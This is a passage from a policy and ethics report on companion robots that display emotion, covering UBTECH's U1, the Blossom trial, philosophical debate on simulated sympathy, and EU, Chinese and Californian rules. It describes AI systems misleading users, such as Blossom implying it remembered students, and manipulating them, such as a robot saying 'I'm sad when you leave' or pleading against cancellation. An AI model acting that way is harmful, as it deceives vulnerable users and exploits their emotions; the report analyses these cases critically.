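Other recent experiments provide only indirect evidence about the result. Tran and colleagues, for example, tested sympathetic replies from Furhat, but they measured reactions to a single conversation rather than changes in mental health. A convincing follow-up to the Blossom trial would use a current model, last for months and include a comparison group that receives no exercises until later.

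### What UBTECH says about the U1

UBTECH (2026) unveiled the U1 in Shenzhen on 30 June and reported 13,361 orders by that day. According to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026), prices run from 119,800 yuan for the U1 Lite, which has only part of a body, to 990,000 yuan (about $137,000) for the most expensive male version. Only adults may buy or operate one.

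The launch announcement makes large claims in terms that are hard to check.

| UBTECH's claim | What the announcement leaves out |
|---|---|
| The U1 recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy | Whose emotions, from which signals, and who decided the right answers |
| It has a 500-millisecond "intuitive response" | How long it takes to give a full spoken answer |
| It remembers its user and responds without a wake word | How often it remembers wrongly or speaks at a bad moment |
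| It processes data locally first, with little use of the cloud | What data still leaves the robot, and whether any outsider has checked |
| It offers emotional and psychological support | Any trial with users |

Even if the 90% figure holds in a living room, a robot that judges the emotion in 50 remarks could misread up to five. Mistaking despair for tiredness also matters far more than mistaking amusement for joy, so average accuracy isn't the most useful measure.

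The announcement also attributes the U1's "deep reasoning" to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which may weaken the privacy claim because models that large normally run in data centres. Even if the robot keeps its memories on board, as eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* reports, it might still send what a user has just said to a server.

eWeek reports that the U1 can't climb stairs or do physical household chores, and that it runs for two to four hours on a charge. At the launch, UBTECH's chief executive, Zhou Jian, defended a price of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for a robot that can keep someone company, look appealing and do chores, which the U1 can't do.

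UBTECH also plans to donate 100 customised robots in 2026, with faces and voices that recreate "designated individuals". Its list of recipients includes older people living alone and children growing up apart from one or both parents, although the company sells the U1 only to adults. KrASIA's *UBTech's Uworld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* also lists families who have lost their only child. Some of these parents could therefore receive a robot with their dead child's face and voice.

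The California team excluded severely depressed students from its trial because its system was untested, whereas UBTECH proposes to start with some of the people most likely to be in distress. A donation programme could be a good way to learn whether such robots help, but only if someone independent measures the recipients' wellbeing before and after they receive a robot, and can remove any robot that is making things worse.

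### A robot that says "I'm so sorry"

Suppose a woman tells a companion robot that her husband has died, and it shows a sad face and says, "I'm so sorry." The robot's face and words match each other and suit her news, but they don't match what it can feel.

Sparrow and Sparrow (*In the hands of machines*, 2006) argue that this is enough to make it wrong. They were writing about care for older people, long before robots could hold an open conversation. They argue that a robot can't be sorry, because real concern depends on sharing human frailties, including mortality. If the woman feels cared for, she must be mistaken about the robot. The mistake does her no good, since people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. Most of us would refuse to spend our lives in a machine that gave us the illusion of a better life. So anyone who gives her the robot to make her feel cared for is deceiving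 her, even if they mean well.

The weakest step in Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is the claim that a robot can comfort people only if they mistakenly believe it cares. In the Blossom trial, distress fell most among students who used worksheets, which nobody believes care about them. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people may enjoy a robot without being fooled, but they compare this enjoyment to having an interesting view from the window. They also count unconscious reactions as delusions. This makes the claim hard to disprove, because a widow who feels better after talking to a robot could count as deluded even if she knows it is a machine.

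Their argument works better as a test. If the woman would lose all her comfort if she learned how the robot produced its reply, then her comfort depended on a mistake.

We can't look inside other people, so we judge their feelings by what they do. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that we should judge robots the same way. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism. It is a view about evidence and doesn't require that robots feel anything. It implies that "I'm so sorry" isn't deceptive merely because a robot says it, but the rest of the robot's behaviour has to fit. If the robot says this to a widow and plays a happy dance a moment later, or asks the next morning how her husband is, she has reason to think the sympathy was false.

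Blossom sometimes failed this test. It said things like "Let's talk about this next time", although it stored no information between sessions, and some students came to believe it remembered them.

Danaher considers it a more serious wrong to hide a capacity the robot does have. If the robot looks sad while it records the widow for a marketing company, its expression helps lower her guard, and Danaher calls this betrayal. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters.

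The main difficulty for Danaher is that behaviour is good evidence of a feeling only if it would probably be absent without the feeling. A dog that whimpers hasn't studied how whimpering affects people. A language model learned "I'm so sorry" from text written by people, many of whom were sorry, and on a robot like Furhat an engineer has tied the label "sad" to three facial movements. Such a robot would say and show the same things without any feeling. Danaher's reply to critics who think only biological creatures can feel doesn't address this objection, which is about how the behaviour came about.

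In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) argue that people treat a social robot as they treat a puppet, and so don't need to believe that the robot is sorry. They distinguish the physical machine, the machine seen as a depiction (as marble can be seen as a statue of David), and the character it depicts. On this view, the character is sorry even though the machine isn't, just as Hamlet dies even though the actor playing him doesn't.

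The woman's own feelings are still real. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which students watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias*. About a fifth of them cried at a mother's grief, without believing that the actress had lost a daughter. Clark and Fischer also cite a study of an online forum for owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo. Three-quarters of the posts used words such as "toy" or "battery", but owners also wrote that they cared about the dog and even that it was part of the family.

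This account fits better than the idea of delusion for adults who know they are talking to a machine. It also explains why not everyone responds. When a robot greeted people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% greeted it back, compared with 40% for a talking wheelchair in a laboratory. Some widows would find the robot's condolence touching, while others would find it absurd.

But the account depends on the user distinguishing the character from the machine. According to Clark and Fischer, children take years to learn this fully. Bereaved parents may also find it hard if the machine has their son's face and voice, especially because the language model would be inventing what he says.

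A character can also do real things. Clark and Fischer point out that a robot playing football with someone really kicks the ball. Similarly, the robot in the example may really store what the woman told it. If it promises to remember her husband's name or to call her daughter, she may rely on the promise, and telling her later that it was part of the play won't help.

The sad face therefore seems acceptable for an adult who understands what the robot is, but false statements that she might act on are not acceptable. Designers can prevent many of these statements by using the system prompt to forbid the robot to promise anything its software can't do, and by having a separate program check replies for such promises.

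*Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, September 2026) reported a humanoid that can cry during an emotional conversation. Sparrow and Sparrow had given shedding tears for someone as an example of a response that robots could not genuinely make. A crying robot can imitate the tears without sharing the frailty behind them. A practical objection is that people feel obliged to comfort someone who cries, so a widow could end up looking after the robot. Its designers should find out whether this happens before they offer it to anyone in mourning.

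### Dependence and private disclosures

A person depends on a robot in a harmful way if they can't easily stop using it or if it crowds out other parts of their life. The Blossom trial shows little sign of this. Once the exercises became optional, students with the robot used it on about two days out of seven, less often than students with the chatbot used theirs. Several students turned to the robot only after a bad day. One reported fewer panic attacks, which is encouraging, but this is a single account with nothing to compare it to.

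Two weeks with a robot that leads exercises can't show how people would respond to a lifelike companion that remembers its owner and starts conversations. Global Times quotes a social media user who would gladly pay for a companion that will "never betray you or abandon you", and another who suspects that people who buy an "endlessly gentle" companion will lose patience with human beings. Neither had lived with the robot. To find out who is right, researchers could track how many hours buyers spend with the U1 and with other people over a year, and compare the buyers with people still on the waiting list.

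The evidence on disclosure is better. The students who used Blossom revealed more about themselves as the two weeks went on, even though they had consented to video and audio recording at the start of each session. That may help in therapy, but a robot in a bedroom could also collect more sensitive material than a chatbot would. A robot that responds without a wake word has to keep sensing the room, and visitors may not know that it is doing so.

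UBTECH says users can view, export and delete their data at any time, according to KrASIA. These controls are useful if they work. An outside laboratory could check them by recording what the robot transmits during a private conversation, then testing whether anything remains after the user deletes it.

### Comfort in place of human help

Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that robots would replace human carers whatever their designers intended, because staff are the largest cost in care homes. In Australia, where they were writing, staff accounted for 75% to 80% of operating costs in homes for people with high needs. They thought even a cleaning robot could do harm, since a cleaner may be the only person an isolated resident talks to all day. Their account of the incentives for replacing staff is plausible, but it's a forecast, not evidence of what homes with robots have done.

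In the Blossom trial, the robot sometimes encouraged students to seek help from other people. It told one student to talk to people who cared, and the student went to a best friend and dealt with problems they had been putting off. But the students did their therapy homework without a therapist, who would normally assign and review it. Kian and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a test of complete therapy.

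Sparrow and Sparrow propose a fair way to decide, in which older people hear from roboticists and their critics and then choose between a robot and realistic alternatives, including fewer hours of human care. Comparing a robot with nothing makes it look too good. If an hour of a visitor's time cost 100 yuan, the price of the cheapest U1 would pay for three hours of company a week for more than seven years. Some people might still prefer the robot, particularly if they want to talk at night or are ashamed of what they have to say.

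### When someone is in danger

Nobody knows how Blossom would have responded to a suicidal student, because the team sensibly excluded the students at greatest risk. Blossom's safeguards would probably not be enough for a product. The automatic check screened the therapist's advice for problems but did not assess whether the student was in danger. If a student hinted at suicide and GPT-3.5 replied with breathing tips, the check might pass the reply because the tips were harmless. The same model wrote and checked the replies, so it could easily miss the hint both times.

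The helpline number came at the end of the session, so anyone who closed the laptop halfway through would not see it. Students also complained that the robot tried to end conversations too early. Ending early is annoying when the subject is an exam, but it could be dangerous if someone is working up to saying that they want to die.

A safer design would check the user's words as well as the robot's. If it found signs of danger, it would stop any playful movement, give the helpline number at once and, if the user had consented in advance, alert a person. Before anyone is at risk, developers can test the system on several hundred messages written by clinicians, from vague hints to plain statements, and count how often it misses a sign of danger or raises a false alarm. They should also test it on speech, since a robot that misheard "I'm sad" as "you're sad" could mishear a more serious statement.

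UBTECH's announcement mentions an "end-to-end safety framework" but doesn't explain what the U1 does in a crisis. People may assume it does a lot. One person quoted by Global Times would buy the robot if it could call emergency services when she fell ill. The battery lasts at most four hours, so the robot might be off in an emergency.

### When the service ends

A companion robot can stop working because its maker runs out of money. Moxie was a small robot that held conversations with children and cost about $800. In December 2024 its maker, the American company Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie relied on remote servers to hold a conversation, so families learned that their robots would soon stop talking even if the hardware still worked. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and some parents posted videos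 of children in tears.

The videos show that the news upset some children, but not how long they stayed upset or whether it was worse than losing a favourite toy. Even so, Embodied had sold Moxie as a friend when the robot depended on the company's next round of investment. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. This kept some of the robots working, but families without the technical skills or time to set it up still lost theirs.

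The risk is greater for a robot made to resemble a dead relative. If the servers shut down or an update changed its voice, a bereaved family could feel they had lost that person again. UBTECH's preference for processing data on the robot would help only if the U1 can still hold a conversation without the company's servers. Buyers should know before they pay which functions would still work without them. A maker could set aside money to keep the servers running for several months after it closes, so owners have time to say goodbye or move to software they control.

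## Laws and standards for robots that display emotion

None of the main rules for companion robots in the European Union, China or California clearly stops a robot from telling an adult that it is sad. Lawmakers have paid more attention to machines that read people's emotions and to chatbots that people come to depend on. The closest rule is a clause on gestures and facial expressions in an EU machinery law that applies from 20 January 2027.

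An invented home robot helps to compare the rules. It has a movable head and arms, a camera, and a language model with access to past conversations. When its owner, who lives alone, puts on a coat, the robot lowers its head and says, "I'm sad when you leave."

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive and mainly binds manufacturers. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) counts robot autonomy among the regulation's new subjects.

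Annex III of the regulation contains health and safety requirements for the design of machines. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce the physical and psychological stress on a machine's operator to the minimum possible, and lists seven principles to take into account. The last, point (g), concerns machinery with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. "Where relevant", the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to do two things:

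- respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example "verbally through words and non-verbally through gestures, facial expressions or body movement"
- communicate its planned actions to operators, such as what it is going to do and why, "in a comprehensible manner".

A robot that dances while its owner describes a death would probably fail the first requirement. The sad farewell would probably pass, because the lowered head suits the words and the clause doesn't require the emotion to be real. But point (g) is part of a duty to reduce stress, so if tests showed that owners felt guilty every time they went out, the manufacturer would have a legal as well as a moral reason to change the line.

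It is less clear which robots the clause covers, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues, in a discussion of safety components, that a model counts even if its parameters stay fixed after sale, because its training lets it respond to new patterns. That is a trade blog's opinion, and the regulation's references to a machine's "learning phase" suggest a narrower meaning. A robot that remembers its owner and adapts to her is more likely to count as self-evolving than one that starts afresh each time.

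The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use and information technology equipment, insofar as EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A companion robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but lawyers could dispute whether it is a household appliance like a vacuum cleaner. Point (g) might therefore apply to a robot in a hotel lobby but not to the same robot in a living room, where people are more likely to become attached to it. If it did not apply, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation would still require the robot to be safe. That regulation's preamble mentions risks to mental health from connected products, but the regulation has no clause on gestures or faces.

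### The EU AI Act

The emotion rules in the EU's AI Act mainly cover systems that detect emotion. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their face or voice. Since February 2025, the Act has banned these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who deploys one elsewhere has had to inform the people exposed to it.

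The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer is a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If the sad robot read faces in the lounge of a care home, the home would have to tell the residents, but the owner in the example wouldn't have to tell her visitors because her use is personal.

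Software that infers sadness from a transcript probably falls outside the definition of emotion recognition, because it works from words. Fluid-Xpress, which reads a person's face through a camera, would count. The Furhat robot that reacted to GPT-4o's reading of people's words probably wouldn't, even if it showed them the same concerned expression.

Makers of emotion recognition systems will also have to meet the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk AI from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed this date from August 2026.

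The Act also requires providers to design AI systems so that people know by the start of an interaction that they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered. According to TrustArc, the duty doesn't apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and providers must give special consideration to children and vulnerable people.

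The disclosure rule does little about the farewell, because the owner already knows she is talking to a robot. She may not know whether the robot minds her leaving, and the rule doesn't require the maker to tell her.

The Act's ban on manipulation is more relevant. It covers AI that distorts people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An owner who stays at home for another five minutes has not suffered significant harm. One who gradually stopped seeing friends might have, but it would be hard to prove that the robot was the cause.

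The omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery. The Commission must write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine. AI that only provides convenience or user assistance doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A language model that only chooses a robot's words and expressions will therefore probably fall outside the requirements.

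Under the change, only a few of the AI Act's articles still apply to AI that counts as high-risk machinery, and they don't include the articles on manipulation and disclosure. A literal reading would exempt a robot's maker from the disclosure duty because the robot's AI was more dangerous. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and a court might well reject that reading.

### A voluntary standard on emulated empathy

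IEEE, an international association of engineers, published the standard IEEE 7014-2024 on "emulated empathy", which means roughly what this report calls simulated empathy. The standard covers systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions, so it applies to apps and robots that display emotion as well as those that recognize it.

The standard sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using such systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company could probably comply and still keep the farewell, as long as it had considered how the line would affect listeners. The standard may be most useful to large buyers, such as a chain of care homes, which could write it into a purchase contract and ask the maker to justify every line in which the robot claims a feeling.

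### China's rules on human-like interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments published interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures took effect on 15 July and make providers liable if they don't comply.

Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, writes that the rules cover services that provide sustained, human-like emotional interaction to the public in China. Because the scope depends on what the service does and not on the device, the rules probably apply to a companion robot such as UBTECH's U1.

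China's measures on human-like AI services address displayed emotion most directly where children are involved. Providers may not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses, according to the Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). A robot that sobbed whenever a four-year-old left for nursery might break this rule, which would not cover a single sad remark to an adult.

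Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists dependence among the growing risks of artificial intimacy services. The draft rules that China's regulator released for comment in December 2025 barred providers from making dependence a design goal. They also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. Europe restricts emotion recognition, also to protect people, so a robot maker could have trouble designing one product for both markets.

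Another clause in the draft barred services that simulate an older user's relatives. UBTECH's plan to give older people robots that recreate particular individuals could have violated that clause.

### California's chatbot law and talking toys

California's governor approved SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to operators, anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* quotes the definition of a companion chatbot, whose criteria include being "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

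The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain such a relationship or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". The sad robot does both, so it would lose the exemption and its maker would probably count as an operator. But the maker wouldn't have to remove the farewell. As enacted, the law requires:

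- a notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might take it for a human
- a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts
- for users the operator knows are minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* also requires annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. The suicide protocol is valuable for any companion robot, since people may confide in it when they are alone. The three-hour reminder suits a toy like Gabbo poorly, because a toy can respond dismissively to a sad child within the first few minutes.

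Lawmakers have also proposed or adopted rules specifically for toys. In January 2026, Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, introduced SB 867, a bill that would place a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots. The ban would prevent replies like Gabbo's, but it would also keep better toys off the market. The EU adopted a toy safety regulation in 2025 that covers children's mental health, but it won't apply until August 2030.

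The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI-enabled toys start on 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They apply only if the AI is a safety component of the toy or is itself the toy, and only if the toy needs a third-party safety assessment. A soft toy with a cheerful chatbot inside could fall outside them. The Cambridge researchers' recommendations on testing and labelling, which are not law, would cover it.

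### Where the sad farewell falls

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers physical robots | Reading emotion | Displaying emotion | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, but perhaps not in homes | No specific rule | Must be appropriate | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Yes | Banned in some places, disclosed in others | Only if manipulative and harmful | Only if manipulative and harmful |
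| IEEE 7014-2024 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit |
| China's interim measures | In force | Probably | Required in the 2025 draft | Limits on content for minors | A stated concern |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Probably | No specific rule | No direct limit | Break reminders for minors |

If the owner is an adult who knows that the robot is a machine, the farewell is probably legal under all of these rules. The maker could also have the robot look sadder each time she left. Legal restrictions would be more likely to apply if the robot were designed to exploit her age or disability and she was seriously harmed, or if the listener were a child in China.

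General consumer law might also apply if the robot displayed sadness to sell something, for example by pleading with her not to cancel a subscription. It would apply only because of the sale, so the same sad face would be allowed at the front door, where the robot is selling nothing.

### Physical safety has numbers

The Machinery Regulation is much more specific about bodily harm. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping. Technical standards add numerical limits. ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people in factories. It limits the force with which a robot may press on a person's face to 65 newtons, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and an engineer can check this with a sensor.

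Physical safety is still hard to achieve, even though developers know what counts as a mistake. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that even a strong wind can trouble an advanced humanoid. They calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or social and ethical questions.

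The Machinery Regulation mentions psychological stress in its section on ergonomics and in a section on moving parts, but gives no way to measure it. A robot that makes its owner feel guilty for going to work could therefore pass every collision test. Measures against collisions can also create an emotional mismatch. For example, when Pepper's arms are slowed to prevent collisions, they finish a friendly wave after the greeting has ended.

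Some emotional failures are easy to count. For example, a tester could say goodbye to the robot a hundred times and record how often it objects. The rule about stop commands should also apply to conversation, so that a robot stops talking when someone asks it to. No such rule protected the boy whose toy ignored "Go to bed."

### Should the law cover displayed emotion?

The best reason to regulate displayed emotion is that users can't check it. An owner can see that a robot's arm is broken, but not whether its sadness comes from anything more than a line in the system prompt. The maker may also profit if she uses the robot more, and one software update can add the same sad farewell to robots in thousands of homes. People who think simulated sympathy is often harmless can still object to a company using it to keep customers from leaving the house.

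One objection is that the rules would be too vague. Even a cautious manufacturer couldn't tell from "adequately and appropriately" which smiles an inspector would accept. California's law already has this problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may not know whether repeated interactions count as "sustained", and Crowell & Moring argue that the law's definition could cover ordinary website assistants.

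Technical standards could make the wording more precise, but they take time to write. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Standards for appropriate facial expressions would be harder to write, particularly because expressions mean different things in different cultures.

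A broad rule could also make robots worse. Manufacturers might give them blank faces to avoid breaking it, although appropriate expressions made the robot Furhat seem more human and understanding. A robot that looks concerned when someone is crying may be useful even if it feels nothing. Some adults would pay for a robot that pretends to miss them, and it isn't obvious that the law should stop them.

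The evidence of harm is weak as well. Neither the small Cambridge study of Gabbo nor PIRG's toy tests can show how hearing a sad farewell every morning for a year affects someone. Waiting for such a study also has a drawback, because thousands of people may already own the robot by the time it ends.

These objections are strong against a general rule that robots must display appropriate emotions, but much weaker against a narrow ban on robots expressing distress when someone leaves, switches them off or cancels a service. Inspectors could check compliance with a scripted test, and robots could still smile, sympathise with bad news and say, "See you later." Adults who wanted a robot to pretend to miss them could turn that feature on, but toys for young children would not have the setting.
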